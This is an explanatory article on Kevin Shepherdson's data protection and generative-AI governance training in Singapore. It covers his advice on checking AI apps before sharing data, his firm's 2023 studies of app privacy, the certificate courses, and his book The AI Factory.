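# Kevin Shepherdson's courses and talks on generative-AI governance for organizations

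## From data protection training to generative AI

Kevin Shepherdson is the chief executive of Straits Interactive, a Singapore company he founded in 2013 to help businesses comply with privacy law. Since 2023, the company has also taught them to use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. His courses and talks are for people who work with AI tools but do not program them, such as compliance staff, managers and owners of small firms. Straits Interactive sells the training and an AI platform, Capabara, so Shepherdson has a commercial interest in the advice he gives.

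### Basic concepts

Personal data is information about a person who can be identified from it, alone or combined with other information. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), passed in 2012, governs how private organizations collect, use and disclose such data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and can bind companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

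A data protection officer (DPO) is responsible for an organization's compliance with these laws. The PDPA requires every organization it covers to appoint one, while the GDPR requires one only in certain cases, such as for public bodies. *New Episode*, from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, lists among a DPO's tasks advising on compliance, cooperating with regulators and building data protection into systems at the design stage. AI governance is broader, consisting of the rules, roles and checks by which an organization decides how its people may use AI and who answers for the results.

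### Training data protection officers

Shepherdson's background is in the technology industry, not law. He told the magazine CEO Insights Asia, in *Kevin Shepherdson*, that he worked on the Sound Blaster sound card at Creative Technology, then built a business intelligence system at Sun Microsystems and ran demand generation at Oracle Asia Pacific.

Straits Interactive grew out of the need to comply with Singapore's telemarketing rules. Under the PDPA, people can put their phone numbers on a Do-Not-Call Registry, and companies must check it before sending marketing messages or calling. In 2013 the managing director of a real estate company asked Shepherdson for help with the coming rules, as he recounts in DPEX Network's *From New Regulations to Generative AI* (2023), first published in The Manila Times. He and Alvin Toh, a former colleague from Sun, built an app called Spidergate that automated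 the check. Shepherdson had hoped to make a few hundred dollars a month from it. The app brought in a million in its first year, according to DPEX Network's *Founder of Singapore's first privacy management software company went off the beaten path* (2024), which summarizes a newspaper profile.

In 2014 the company added privacy management software and a hands-on course for DPOs. Many companies treated privacy as a matter for lawyers, but Shepherdson offered to show their staff what to do each day, an approach he calls operational compliance. He set it out at length with the former regulator William Hioe and the privacy lawyer Lyn Boxall in *88 privacy breaches to beware of* (Shepherdson, Hioe and Boxall, 2016), and a new version, *99 privacy breaches to beware of*, followed in 2018. Shepherdson and his colleagues argue that breaches happen even in organizations with all the policies the law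 requires, because of everyday failures such as careless habits, indiscreet messages and unchecked suppliers. Every chapter has an action checklist. Shepherdson told CEO Insights Asia that he later applied the same approach to generative AI.

New data protection laws created the market for Straits Interactive. According to Shepherdson, only Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines had such laws in Southeast Asia when the company started. He expected the rest of the region to follow, and Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam have since done so. He trained staff of the Philippine privacy regulator and brought the certifications of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's main membership body, to the region. By July 2017 the company had about 300 clients, according to APAC CIOOutlook's *Straits Interactive*.

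The following year the company began a larger partnership with SMU Academy, the professional training arm of Singapore Management University. On 16 July 2018 SMU Academy (2018) announced two advanced certificates and a scheme to retrain mid-career workers, including retired police officers, as DPOs. The announcement was part of the launch of the Data Protection Excellence (DPEX) Network, which The Business Times (2018) described as a way for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to train their own DPOs. The network has since become a professional community with webinars, articles, job listings and a research arm, the DPEX Centre. Shepherdson wrote in 2023 that his company created the network in response to COVID-19, but the 2018 announcements predate the pandemic. The network may well have taken its present form during the pandemic.

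Singapore Management University (2019) reported that the partners had trained 1,500 professionals that year, 50% more than in 2018, through 15 courses. By March 2022, there had been more than 8,000 enrolments in over 25 courses, according to Singapore Management University (2022). Each enrolment is a place on a course, so people who took several modules may be counted more than once. Much of this activity was based on a forecast that Singapore would need more than 10,000 skilled data protection professionals by 2020. The forecast came from the DPEX Centre, and therefore from the company selling the courses.

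### Three steps, and an early AI course

In *The 2025 AI Scorecard* (2025), Shepherdson writes that the DPO's job began as strict legal compliance and that COVID-19 then pushed it towards data governance, by which he means raising the value of an organization's data while reducing the risks. He says ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, added AI governance and digital transformation to the job. His company changed in a similar way. He told CEO Insights Asia that the pandemic interrupted its growth and forced it to tie compliance to clients' business goals.

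The middle step was the Advanced Certificate in Data Governance Systems, which the partners announced in March 2022. Its modules covered records management, audits, privacy in mobile apps and two international standards for management systems. Singapore Management University quoted Shepherdson describing it as a way to take data protection skills to the next level. The third step, a certificate in generative AI, followed in June 2023.

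The sequence was less orderly in practice than this account suggests. APAC CIOOutlook reported that as early as 2017, clients were asking to use Straits Interactive's privacy software for information security and corporate governance, and that the company widened its advisory work to suit them. The company was also teaching AI governance before it launched the data governance certificate.

That earlier teaching was a two-day module with SMU Academy, "Data Ethics and AI Governance Frameworks". It was running by March 2021, when the earliest participant comments in DPEX Network's *Data Ethics and AI Governance Frameworks* are dated, and one participant called it new. A third-party directory listing, Malaysia School's *Advanced Certificate in Governance, Risk Management and Data Compliance Module 3*, gives the course reference as TGS-2020513009, which suggests but doesn't prove that the course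 was registered in 2020. The company also referred people to the module after Shepherdson moderated a November 2021 webinar on AI governance, which is summarized in DPEX Network's *Governing AI & Privacy in ASEAN* (2021). The module therefore came at least 20 months before ChatGPT and more than two years before the generative-AI certificate. The university has called it the first in Singapore to cover data ethics, while Shepherdson says only that his company was one of the first to introduce such a course.

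The module was designed for DPOs, compliance managers and heads of audit or risk. It began with business ethics and the basics of how AI works, then covered published principles, chiefly Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. This voluntary guidance, first issued in 2019, covers how companies that use AI should assign responsibility internally, decide how much human involvement a given decision needs, manage their data and models, and communicate with the people affected. Participants learned to draft a code of ethics for their own organization. According to their comments, the trainers used tic-tac-toe to explain algorithms and had the class carry out an "Ethical Data Impact Assessment" of a money-lending app in the Philippines.

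In 2021, the course focused on AI that analyses data about people and helps to make decisions about them, as a lending app might. Its published outline does not cover the different problem of an employee pasting a client's file into a chatbot. The later courses were for the same audience and also taught the habit of assessing a system before relying on it. In late 2026, SMU Academy still listed Shepherdson as one of the teachers of its *Advanced Certificate in Governance, Risk Management and Data Compliance Module 3*, but gave no date for the next session.

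### Why data protection officers

Shepherdson argues that DPOs should have a large part in AI governance because of the work they already do. To comply with privacy law, an organization has to know what personal data it holds, where the data came from and who receives it. The DPO usually keeps the record of this information. AI systems process more and more of the same data, so the DPO is well placed to notice when a new tool starts using it.

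Shepherdson gives an example in *The 2025 AI Scorecard*, his review of six workplace trends that he calls the six Cs. Departments began downloading free AI models and running them on laptops without going through procurement. This is a form of shadow AI, the use of AI by staff without their organization's knowledge or approval. A data protection officer who had mapped the data flowing to a known supplier now had personal data moving through laptops that nobody monitored. Shepherdson gives no figures on how common this was.

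Others have also noticed the job expanding. Forvis Mazars' *The evolving role of the DPO in AI governance* reports that public-sector data protection staff at a Dublin roundtable described growing expectations that they contribute to AI governance. The IAPP observed that the GDPR's description of a DPO's tasks, agreed in 2016, read very differently by 2024. Both organizations have a commercial interest in the subject, since Forvis Mazars is a consultancy and the IAPP sells certifications. Straits Interactive (2024) announced in January that it would teach the IAPP's new AI Governance Professional course in Singapore.

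The Singapore authorities have also brought the two fields closer together. In July 2026 the privacy regulator issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI (*PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development*, Singapore Business Review, 2026). In the same week IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, agreed a three-year partnership with the IAPP to expand training in both AI governance and data protection (*IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training*, Singapore Business Review, 2026).

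This supports the view that DPOs should take part in AI governance. Whether they should run it is a separate question, because many of the problems with AI fall outside data protection. A chatbot can misstate a shop's refund policy, or a marketing image can copy an illustrator's work, without involving any personal data. Bias overlaps with privacy law where a system makes decisions about identifiable people, but a DPO can confirm that a company collected its data lawfully and still not know whether its hiring tool favours one group over another. Testing for that takes statistics and some knowledge of hiring.

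David Bodoff, an AI expert at the University of Haifa, made a similar point when he spoke at Shepherdson's 2021 webinar. He said that the ethics of AI and of data overlap a great deal, but that some uses of AI could "feel wrong" while complying with privacy rules. Shepherdson's later teaching allows for this, as the syllabus in DPEX Network's *Responsible Use and Ethical Management of Generative AI* treats bias and fairness separately from privacy and security.

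Shepherdson wants DPOs to play a major role in digital transformation as well as in AI governance, which could also compromise their independence. A DPO who helps to choose and design an AI system may end up reviewing their own decisions, and the GDPR forbids giving a DPO other duties that create a conflict of interest. In the same article, however, Shepherdson recommends that a chief AI officer or AI governance officer have the final say over what AI systems produce. That division of labour is easier to defend than his closing description of the DPO as the "architect of trust".

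### From warnings to capability

Much of what Shepherdson said publicly in 2023 concerned risk. He gave a webinar in April on checking AI apps, and his company's researchers reviewed the privacy policies and terms of use of 100 such apps. They presented the results that July to more than 150 people, and Shepherdson wrote in a Manila Times article that the practices they found were questionable, particularly among startups. When the generative-AI certificate launched, Singapore Management University (2023) quoted him predicting that the technology would transform business and raising its ethical, privacy and security risks.

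In a retrospective, *2025: A Year of Building AI Capability* (2025), Shepherdson writes that his company moved that year from "teaching about AI" to enabling "real AI capability". By capability he means that an organization can design, run and govern its own AI tools rather than only use other people's. He argues that organizations fail at AI because their skills, processes and governance are fragmented, and seldom because of the technology. He calls data protection the foundation of all this and says it remains non-negotiable.

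Shepherdson writes that after ChatGPT appeared, the company deliberately chose to "evangelise" the value of generative AI first and advocate managing its risks afterwards, and he told CEO Insights Asia the same. But the certificate launched in June 2023 taught business productivity and digital marketing alongside ethics and data protection, so the company promoted AI and addressed its risks more or less together. His goals for students changed more clearly, from choosing AI tools carefully and using them responsibly in 2023 to building them by 2025.

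As evidence of progress, Shepherdson reports that the company brought AI into more than 40 of its courses and was among the winners of a Meta incubator programme with over 20 startups. He says it built a tool there that lets non-technical staff create AI applications. He also cites several awards and a new book, *The AI Factory*, written with Celine Chew and a co-author he calls Professor Jay. These company achievements do not measure what its students could do back at work. He bases his explanation of why organizations fail on what he has seen in practice and provides no data.

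The intended students have also changed. The 2018 programmes were meant to train data protection officers. In New in Asia's interview *Kevin Shepherdson Leads the Charge on AI, Data, & Digital Talent* (2025), Shepherdson described his focus as "the 80%", his figure for the share of professionals who do not work in technology.

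## How he tells organizations to check an AI app

Shepherdson advises organizations to find out who made an AI app, where its data goes and what its terms allow before they give it anything confidential. He gave most of this advice in April 2023, first in an article and then in a 28 April webinar with Lyn Boxall, a co-author of his privacy-breach book.

### Core, clone and combination apps

Shepherdson divided generative-AI apps into three classes, according to DPEX Network's *Unlocking the Power of Generative AI and Navigating AI Governance* (2023), a summary of the webinar. Core apps, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, come from the companies that make the AI models. Clone apps come from other developers, who connect their software to one of those models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Combination apps are existing products to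 which the maker has added generative AI, and Shepherdson later gave Microsoft Copilot as an example.

At the time, OpenAI officially offered ChatGPT only through a web browser. Top10VPN's *Rise of the ChatGPT Clones* describes how mobile developers flooded the app stores with unofficial versions. Boxall doubted that a layperson could tell the classes apart or know which apps were more dangerous.

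Shepherdson also brought up a leak at Samsung, whose employees had entered trade secrets into ChatGPT. Samsung then banned its staff from using such chatbots, according to Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs*. But ChatGPT is a core app, and the employees gave it the secrets themselves, so a check on the supplier would probably not have helped. Boxall drew the more useful lesson that companies need staff training and guidelines for using AI at work.

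Shepherdson then demonstrated how criminals could use the same technology. He had ChatGPT imitate a person's writing style from their social media posts, and he showed realistic images of people who do not exist. Boxall said that experts, who are not named in the summary, expected the quality of scams to improve by 10%. Scammers can work from public posts and photographs, so checking a company's own apps offers little protection against them.

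### Where the data goes

Suppose an employee pastes a customer's contract into a clone app that runs on an OpenAI model. Shepherdson (2023) explains in *AI clone wars* that the app has to send the text to OpenAI's API to get an answer, and that the app's developer gains full access to the text in the process. Anyone the developer works with, such as a hosting company or a contractor, may be able to read it too.

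The contract then reaches OpenAI. By default, the company keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse, according to its developer guide, *Your data*. Some API features, such as file storage, hold data until someone deletes it. OpenAI offers to exclude certain approved customers' logs from human review, which implies that its staff can read the others. The summary goes back through the clone app, so the app's developer can read it as well as the contract.

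Shepherdson was right to worry about the developer between the user and the AI model. Chat & Ask AI, an app from the Turkish company Codeway, connects users to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Millions of people's privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* reports that a security researcher found an exposed database of 300 million messages from more than 25 million of the app's users. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives different totals for the app, 406 million records and more than 18 million users, and attributes the leak to poor security practices. It also reports that the research group CovertLabs found leaks in 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of them AI apps.

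### Does OpenAI train on what users enter?

In the webinar, Shepherdson warned that ChatGPT keeps everything users enter "to train the model", DPEX Network reports. This fairly described the default setting, but users could already opt out. OpenAI had offered an opt-out form for some time, and on 25 April, three days before the webinar, it added a simple switch, according to Proskauer's *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt Out of Inputs Being Used for Training*. OpenAI still kept conversations for 30 days after a user turned the switch off.

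The warning also did not apply to the API. The table compares OpenAI's terms at the time with its terms in late 2026. The earlier terms come from OpenAI's developer guide and its *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, and the later terms come from its *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

| Type of account | April 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free | Training on by default, with an opt-out | The same |
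| ChatGPT, paid personal plan | Training on by default, with an opt-out | The same |
| ChatGPT, business plan | Not yet on sale; OpenAI promised no training by default | No training by default |
| API, which clone apps use | No training by default since 1 March 2023 | No training by default |

A contract entered into a clone app was therefore less likely to end up in OpenAI's training data than one entered into ChatGPT. The clone's developer could still keep it or agree to share it with OpenAI.

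Opting out also has limits. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. Saved chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. On personal accounts, authorized staff and contractors may read chats to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters, and OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review. By November 2023 Shepherdson had adopted more careful wording, warning in *Tapping the Value of Generative AI without the Risks* (2023) that what people type into free tools "could be used" for training.

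### The seven checks

The April article lists seven things to do before sharing company data with an AI provider. For example, a ten-person firm in Singapore that services air conditioners might want to upload 200 customer contracts to a startup's summarizing app. The contracts contain names, home addresses, phone numbers and prices.

1. Assess the provider's reputation, including past security incidents and customer reviews. The firm can search the news for breaches, but a startup that is six months old may have a clean record only because it is new.
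2. Review how the provider processes, stores and secures data. The firm should look in the privacy policy for how long the startup keeps uploads and which AI company receives them.
3. Verify that the provider complies with the relevant laws, such as the PDPA, the GDPR or California's privacy act. This firm's customers live in Singapore, so a statement about the GDPR alone would not tell it enough.
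4. Confirm that the provider uses strong security, such as encryption and access controls. The firm can ask for an independent audit report, since it has no way to inspect the startup's servers.
5. Find out whether the startup has a privacy officer or a security team. An email with a few specific questions would be a quick test.
6. Look into the team's expertise in AI. This has more to do with whether the summaries will be accurate than with whether the contracts will be safe.
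7. Share only the minimum necessary data, and adopt a company policy on generative AI. A summary of payment and cancellation terms does not need the customer's name or address, so the firm could remove them first.

Shepherdson also tells organizations to read the terms of use, especially for clauses that give the provider broad rights over what users upload. He quotes one that he and his colleagues found in "quite a few apps". It gives the provider and its partners a worldwide, royalty-free licence to modify, publish and distribute users' content, and lets them pass that licence on to others. Any online service needs some permission to copy and process uploads, but this clause also allows uses unrelated to running the service. By accepting it, the air-conditioning firm would grant rights over its customers' details that it probably does not have.

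He lists four other parts of the contract to read, without explaining them. An indemnification clause could make the firm pay the startup's legal costs if a customer sued over an upload. A limitation of liability might let the firm recover no more than a few months' fees after a leak. If the startup can change its terms at any time, the firm will have to reread them later. The termination section should make clear what happens to the contracts when the firm closes its account.

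### The two app studies of 2023

The DPEX Centre published two studies that year that Shepherdson has since used to argue for such checks. Both cover the 2023 market and offer little evidence about the apps on sale today.

In one study, researchers searched the Google Play store for "ChatGPT" and examined 100 clone apps with a combined 44 million downloads, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *Singapore-Based Study Flags AI-Linked Privacy Worries* (2023). They compared what developers declared in the store's Data Safety section with the permissions the apps requested. The developers of 46 apps declared that they collected no personal data, but 29 of those apps (63%) requested at least one permission that would let them collect some. These requests don't prove that the apps collected any.

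The developers of 68 apps declared that they shared no personal data with third parties. The researchers called this a direct contradiction, because clone apps send messages to OpenAI. Whether it is one depends on what "sharing" means, since privacy law often distinguishes a supplier that only processes data for a developer from a company that uses the data for its own purposes. Even so, few users who read such a declaration would expect another company to receive their messages. The finding hardest to dispute is that 42% of the developers admitted that users' data could not be deleted.

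Shepherdson had already made a stronger accusation in his April article, that many apps "do not truthfully declare" what they collect. He based this on the personalised ads he and his colleagues saw soon after they began using apps whose developers claimed to collect no personal data. The ads do not prove the declarations false, because advertising networks may already have had profiles of the testers from other apps and websites. The researchers would have had to record what each app sent from the phone to settle the matter.

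The other study covered 113 desktop apps of all three classes and ran from May to July 2023. Daily Guardian published the announcement under the title *New research reveals majority of AI applications fall short of GDPR*. About 14 of the apps (12%) had no published privacy policy, and 35% did not specify how long they kept data. The researchers chose the apps from recommendations, reviews and advertisements, so the sample leaned towards products being promoted or discussed. It does not show how common these problems were among all AI apps, or among those that businesses used most.

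According to the announcement, 63% of the apps cited the GDPR, "only 32%" appeared to fall under it, and 48% of those complied. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 32% is a share of all the apps or only of those that cited the law.

| | If 32% of all 113 apps | If 32% of the 71 apps citing the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fell under the GDPR | about 36 | about 23 |
| Complied | about 17 | about 11 |
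| Did not comply | about 19 | about 12 |
| Non-compliant share of all 113 | 17% | 11% |

The first reading is more likely because a fifth of the apps, or about 23, came from the EU, where the GDPR automatically applies to local companies. The second reading would leave almost no room for apps from elsewhere.

On either reading, the headline that a "majority of AI applications fall short" of the GDPR is misleading. A narrow majority of the apps that fell under the law failed to comply, and those failing apps were at most 17% of the sample. The evidence is stronger on transparency, which the headline also mentioned, since 64% of all the apps were unclear about which AI models they used. But the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, so many of these developers may have had no legal duty to disclose their models.

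Shepherdson's own figures varied too. At a July 2023 event, he said 73 of 130 apps referred to the GDPR, according to DPEX Network's *Bridging Innovation and Responsibility* (2023). That is 56%, and neither number matches the August announcement. He or whoever wrote the summary may have confused 113 with 130.

The company also used the results for marketing. In the announcement, it presented its Certified AI Business Professional course as a response to the findings, and in November Shepherdson cited both studies in an article promoting Capabara.

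Shepherdson (2024) was more measured later. In *The Importance of Diligence for Businesses in Utilising Generative AI Applications*, he wrote that "a significant number" of apps fell short of the GDPR, a claim the study does support. He also extended his warnings to all three classes of app, writing that core apps had leaked users' conversations and that combination apps could expose inexperienced users to data breaches. He told businesses to check the data protection law of the user's own country as well as the provider's policies, and to audit their use of AI regularly.

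### Singapore's official guidance

Three years after the webinar, on 20 July 2026, Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, published guidelines with similar advice. They divide responsibility among those who make AI models, those who build systems and the customers who use them. This division resembles Shepherdson's distinction between core and clone apps, but adds the customer. The customer bears primary responsibility for choosing a system that meets its obligations under the PDPA, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026).

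*Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, explains that a company buying an AI system must get enough information about its suppliers' safeguards to assess those safeguards as a whole. The regulator expects developers to help by sharing details of their security, test results and procedures for handling breaches. The guidelines are advisory, but the firm expects them to play a key role when the regulator decides whether a company has broken the law.

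*Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*, a 28 July 2026 advisory from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and IMDA, is closer to Shepherdson's practical checks. It recommends reputable tools with clear privacy policies and warns about using AI through third-party products such as unofficial mobile apps and browser extensions. Its warning signs include an unknown developer and requests for camera or location access that the app doesn't need. It also advises employees never to enter confidential business data without authorization.

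The advisory also says that when a tool has no clear terms, users should assume the provider can read everything they enter and may train AI models on it. Shepherdson's article has no such rule for when a check produces no answer.

### Can a small firm do this?

A small firm can do some of the checks in an afternoon, such as reading the app's terms, searching for past breaches and comparing the permissions the app requests with what it is supposed to do. Download counts and user ratings are poor substitutes for these checks. Chat & Ask AI had more than 10 million downloads on Google Play, and 58% of the clone apps in the DPEX Centre's study had user ratings that averaged 4.3.

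Legal compliance and security are much harder to judge. Boxall, who worked on the 113-app study, said that many developers did not understand when the GDPR applied to their own products, so a servicing firm with no lawyer is unlikely to do better. Judging security requires evidence that only the provider can supply. OpenAI can cite a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of a company's security controls, but a new startup may have nothing similar.

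The authorities recognize part of the problem. On the same day as the PDPC's guidelines, IMDA published separate ones for chatbots, because information about these tools can be too technical or scattered across several documents, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. IMDA encourages companies that offer chatbots to publish a "Chatbot Info Card" covering the chatbot's limits, its use of data and how to report problems, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI* (2026). The card would save a small firm some reading, but providers do not have to publish one.

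Shepherdson wrote in November 2023 that SMEs would have "great difficulty" governing AI without enough resources. His solution was Capabara, where he said businesses could "confidently upload internal documents". But Capabara ran on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which makes it a clone app by his definition, so a customer would have to put it through the same seven checks.

For a small firm, the last check on his list is the best place to start because it requires the least trust in the provider. Removing personal details from 200 contracts would take the air-conditioning firm some time. But if most follow a standard form, the firm could upload one blank copy and look up the individual prices and dates itself.

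## What the courses and the book teach

Straits Interactive has taught the courses since June 2023, mostly through SMU Academy. An early lesson is to check an app before trusting it. A book, *The AI Factory*, and the company's platform, Capabara, accompany the later courses.

### Courses on responsible use

The Advanced Certificate in Generative AI, Ethics and Data Protection came first. It runs for 12 weekdays in six modules and is for managers, DPOs, compliance staff and other business professionals. At the launch, Singapore Management University said the course would produce "AI Business Professionals", meaning business experts who can ethically adopt generative AI and create value with it. The first five modules teach how generative AI works, how to write prompts (the instructions a user gives an AI model) and how to use the technology in office work, human resources, marketing and training.

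Students must attend at least 75% of each module and pass an assessment. The trainer decides whether this is an online quiz, a presentation or a classroom exercise. The full fee is S$13,080, which government subsidies can reduce to S$1,524, according to SMU Academy's *Advanced Certificate in Generative AI, Ethics and Data Protection*. The next class is due to start on 1 February 2027.

The sixth module, on responsible use, covers eight topics in two days:

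- an introduction to generative AI and ethics
- bias and fairness
- privacy and security
- transparency and explainability, or how far people can understand a system's answers
- ethical decisions and terms of use
- responsible use
- accountability and governance
- putting ethical practices into effect in an organization

DPEX Network names Shepherdson and his colleagues Celine Chew and Sam Williams as the trainers. Students discuss cases, such as the use of generative AI for personalised learning, and develop ways to reduce the ethical risks in their own organizations. They cover four topics a day, so they are unlikely to learn how to test a system for bias.

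The Certified AI Business Professional course is a shorter alternative that lasts two days and costs S$981 before subsidies. The company promoted it in 2023 alongside its study of 113 apps. Applicants need a diploma and two years' work experience. Participants practise with tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, learn to check an app's privacy, security and ethics, and identify what a company's AI policy should contain. The course uses Microsoft's six principles for responsible AI as its ethical framework. It ends with an assessment, which may be a written test. DPEX Network's *Certified AI Business Professional (AI Ethics & Governance)* lists November 2025 as the last scheduled session, with dates for 2026 to follow.

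A three-day course prepares people who already work in AI development, deployment or oversight for the IAPP's AI Governance Professional exam. The IAPP sets the exam, so passing it is more independent evidence of learning than passing a quiz chosen by the trainer. The course covers current and emerging AI laws, the stages of developing an AI system, and risk management. SMU Academy reported that participants would also practise on simulated governance problems with an "AI Tutor" that Straits Interactive developed. The course began on 15 January 2024, and SMU Academy listed another session for 7 December 2026.

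### From using AI to building with it

By November 2025, SMU Academy and Straits Interactive also offered a certificate in designing AI apps. It is for staff, particularly in SMEs, who know their own field but cannot program. They learn to make chatbots and other tools for their company or its clients by writing prompts.

The first module takes two days, according to DPEX Network's *Practical Approach to Large Language Models (LLMs) and Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With retrieval augmented generation, software searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to the model along with the question. A company can therefore have a chatbot answer from its own price list without training a new model.

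The two certificates together make up most of the Industry Graduate Diploma in Generative AI, Large Language Models and AI Governance, which Singapore Management University (2026) announced in January, to start in May. The table lists their modules.

| | Generative AI, Ethics and Data Protection | Apps Design and Prompt Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A practical approach to generative AI | Large language models and retrieval |
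| 2 | Prompts and conversational AI | Apps for human resources |
| 3 | Business productivity and human resources | Apps for learning and development |
| 4 | Digital marketing | Apps for compliance and legal work |
| 5 | Learning management | Apps for sales and customer service |
| 6 | Responsible use and ethical management | Apps for marketing and communications |

Only one of the 12 modules is mainly about governance, although the diploma has that word in its title. According to DPEX Network's *Advanced Certificate in Generative Artificial Intelligence Apps Design and Prompt Engineering*, the subject also comes up in the second certificate, where each module gives guidance on responsible AI, drawing on international standards for managing an AI system and its data from design to retirement.

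Students must also pass an overall exam and either complete a workplace project or attend 16 workshops or networking sessions. For the project, they design an AI tool that solves a real business problem and put it into use. Shepherdson said the diploma closes "the gap between learning and doing", but students who choose the workshops or networking sessions can graduate without doing this. SMU Academy has required a project, workshops or networking in all its industry graduate diplomas since January 2026, although the university presented the applied work as what set this diploma apart.

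The diploma is a large commitment for a small firm. If every module lasts two days, it takes 24 days in class, about a tenth of a working year. The full course fee is S$26,160. Subsidies can reduce this to S$3,048 for an employee sponsored by an SME, but they do not cover another S$1,744 in application, registration, exam and project or workshop fees. Applicants need a degree and five years' work experience, or a diploma and ten years' relevant experience. Graduates can go on to the university's Industry Practice Master of Digital Economy.

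It is unclear whether the diploma started in May 2026 as planned. In October, SMU Academy invited applications for the January 2027 term of its *Industry Graduate Diploma in Generative AI, Large Language Models and AI Governance*, and warned that the January and August intakes might not go ahead if too few people enrolled. Neither SMU Academy nor Straits Interactive appears to have announced a first class.

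### The partnership and the book launch

The diploma came out of a partnership between SMU Academy, Straits Interactive and Singapore's Association of Small and Medium Enterprises (ASME). Singapore Management University (2025) announced it on 11 November 2025, at the launch of *The AI Factory*. ASME contributes its network of SMEs, SMU Academy provides the courses, and Straits Interactive provides the Capabara platform.

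The partners want to train "AI bilingualists", the government's term for workers fluent both in their own field and in using AI. In *What I Witnessed at the AI Factory Book Launch* (2025), Shepherdson traces the term to Singapore's second national AI strategy and says nobody in the hall had heard it before. Many guests told him afterwards that it gave them confidence they could take part without becoming programmers.

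Shepherdson moderated the first of two panels, on how SMEs could move from knowing about AI to building with it. Jack Lim of SMU Academy explained how the certificates would lead to the diploma, and ASME's president, Ang Yuit, argued that SMEs needed more structural support. On the second panel, Shepherdson, his co-authors and Rohit Sharma of the education company upGrad discussed the role of universities. Sharma described a doctorate in generative AI whose students produce business frameworks and prototypes instead of traditional academic papers. Shepherdson and Chew had themselves presented the book's ideas as doctoral assignments less than a year earlier.

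### The AI Factory

Shepherdson wrote the book with Chew, a learning psychologist who heads training at his company, and Jay Gonzalez, a professor at Golden Gate University. The book costs S$32 and is a core text for the diploma. Its main idea is that an organization can treat AI as a production line. In an article also called *The AI Factory* (Shepherdson, 2025), he lists the line's five parts: raw materials, machines, workers, products and quality control.

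The air-conditioning firm from the previous section could apply this model to answering customers' questions. Suppose a customer asks whether the firm charges for moving Friday's appointment. The raw materials are the question, the firm's cancellation policy and the prompt that tells the AI how to reply. The machines are a language model and the platform it runs on, which finds the relevant clause and passes it to the language model. The worker is the office manager, who wrote the prompt and chose the documents, and the product is a draft reply.

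Quality control starts when the manager compares the draft with the policy. If the draft quotes an old fee, the price list may be outdated. In that case, rewriting the prompt won't help, and the manager would need to replace the list and ask again. Before letting the tool answer customers directly, the firm could try it on 50 past questions and count the mistakes.

The comparison is useful because it makes people look for the source of an error, but it can also mislead. A factory machine is built to make the same part every time, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question, and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. Checking every reply reduces the time the firm saves, but some mistakes will reach customers if the manager checks only a sample. Shepherdson recommends human review and regular measurement, but his article gives no rule for how much to check.

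He also describes three levels of skill. At the first, AI fluency, the manager understands what a chatbot can and cannot do and uses one to polish a reply. At the second, "AI literacy in practice", the manager builds a tool that drafts replies from the firm's documents. At the third, AI capability, the firm runs the whole process reliably, with someone responsible for updating the documents, handling complaints and reviewing errors. The first two names are confusing because people normally become literate in a language before they become fluent.

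According to Shepherdson, capability has five elements:

- **Knowledge:** how generative AI works and where it fails. The manager should know that the model can invent a fee.
- **Skills:** writing prompts, judging results and fitting them into everyday work.
- **Tools and technology:** choosing, testing and using suitable platforms while protecting data.
- **Processes:** deciding where AI fits into daily operations, who checks it and how the firm corrects mistakes.
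- **Transformation mindset:** willingness to experiment, keep learning and redesign work, within ethical limits.

Processes matter most if the manager leaves. In *Adoption is not capability*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Sopri (2026) warns that many Singapore firms depend on one person for their entire AI capability. Sending one employee on a course could easily create the same dependence unless that employee writes down how the tool works and trains a colleague.

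A small firm can probably apply the book's advice more easily than some of its examples. The opening chapter uses the cosmetics multinational L'Oréal as a case study, according to the preview site for *The AI Factory* by Shepherdson, Chew and Gonzalez. L'Oréal built AI tools for beauty diagnostics and product recommendations with resources that a ten-person firm does not have.

### Capabara

The book comes with Capabara's Tool Builder Wizard, which helps readers design and test AI tools for their own field without writing code. Participants in the two-day course also get access to Capabara.

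When Shepherdson introduced the platform in November 2023, it had three components. The first was a chatbot with a library of ready-made tools and the option to build others. The second was a knowledge system that answered questions about data protection law and helped SMEs find government grants. The third turned the AI's recommendations into tasks that managers could assign and track. Shepherdson said the platform would support data protection staff rather than replace them.

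Capabara faced strong competition from the start. OpenAI's new GPTs also let people build custom chatbots without code, and Shepherdson noted at the time that they had "wiped out existing startups and applications". A company choosing between such products should compare their security, price and ease of export. The skills of choosing documents, writing prompts and testing answers should carry over to other platforms, but a finished tool may not.

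### The 80/20 split and the hours saved

Shepherdson often divides people into 80% and 20%, but not always into the same groups. In his article on the book, he writes that 20% of the professionals building AI applications have technical backgrounds and 80% do not. On the preview site, the 80% are professionals who only consume what AI produces, and the 20% are those building real capability. At the launch, "the 80%" again meant people outside technology.

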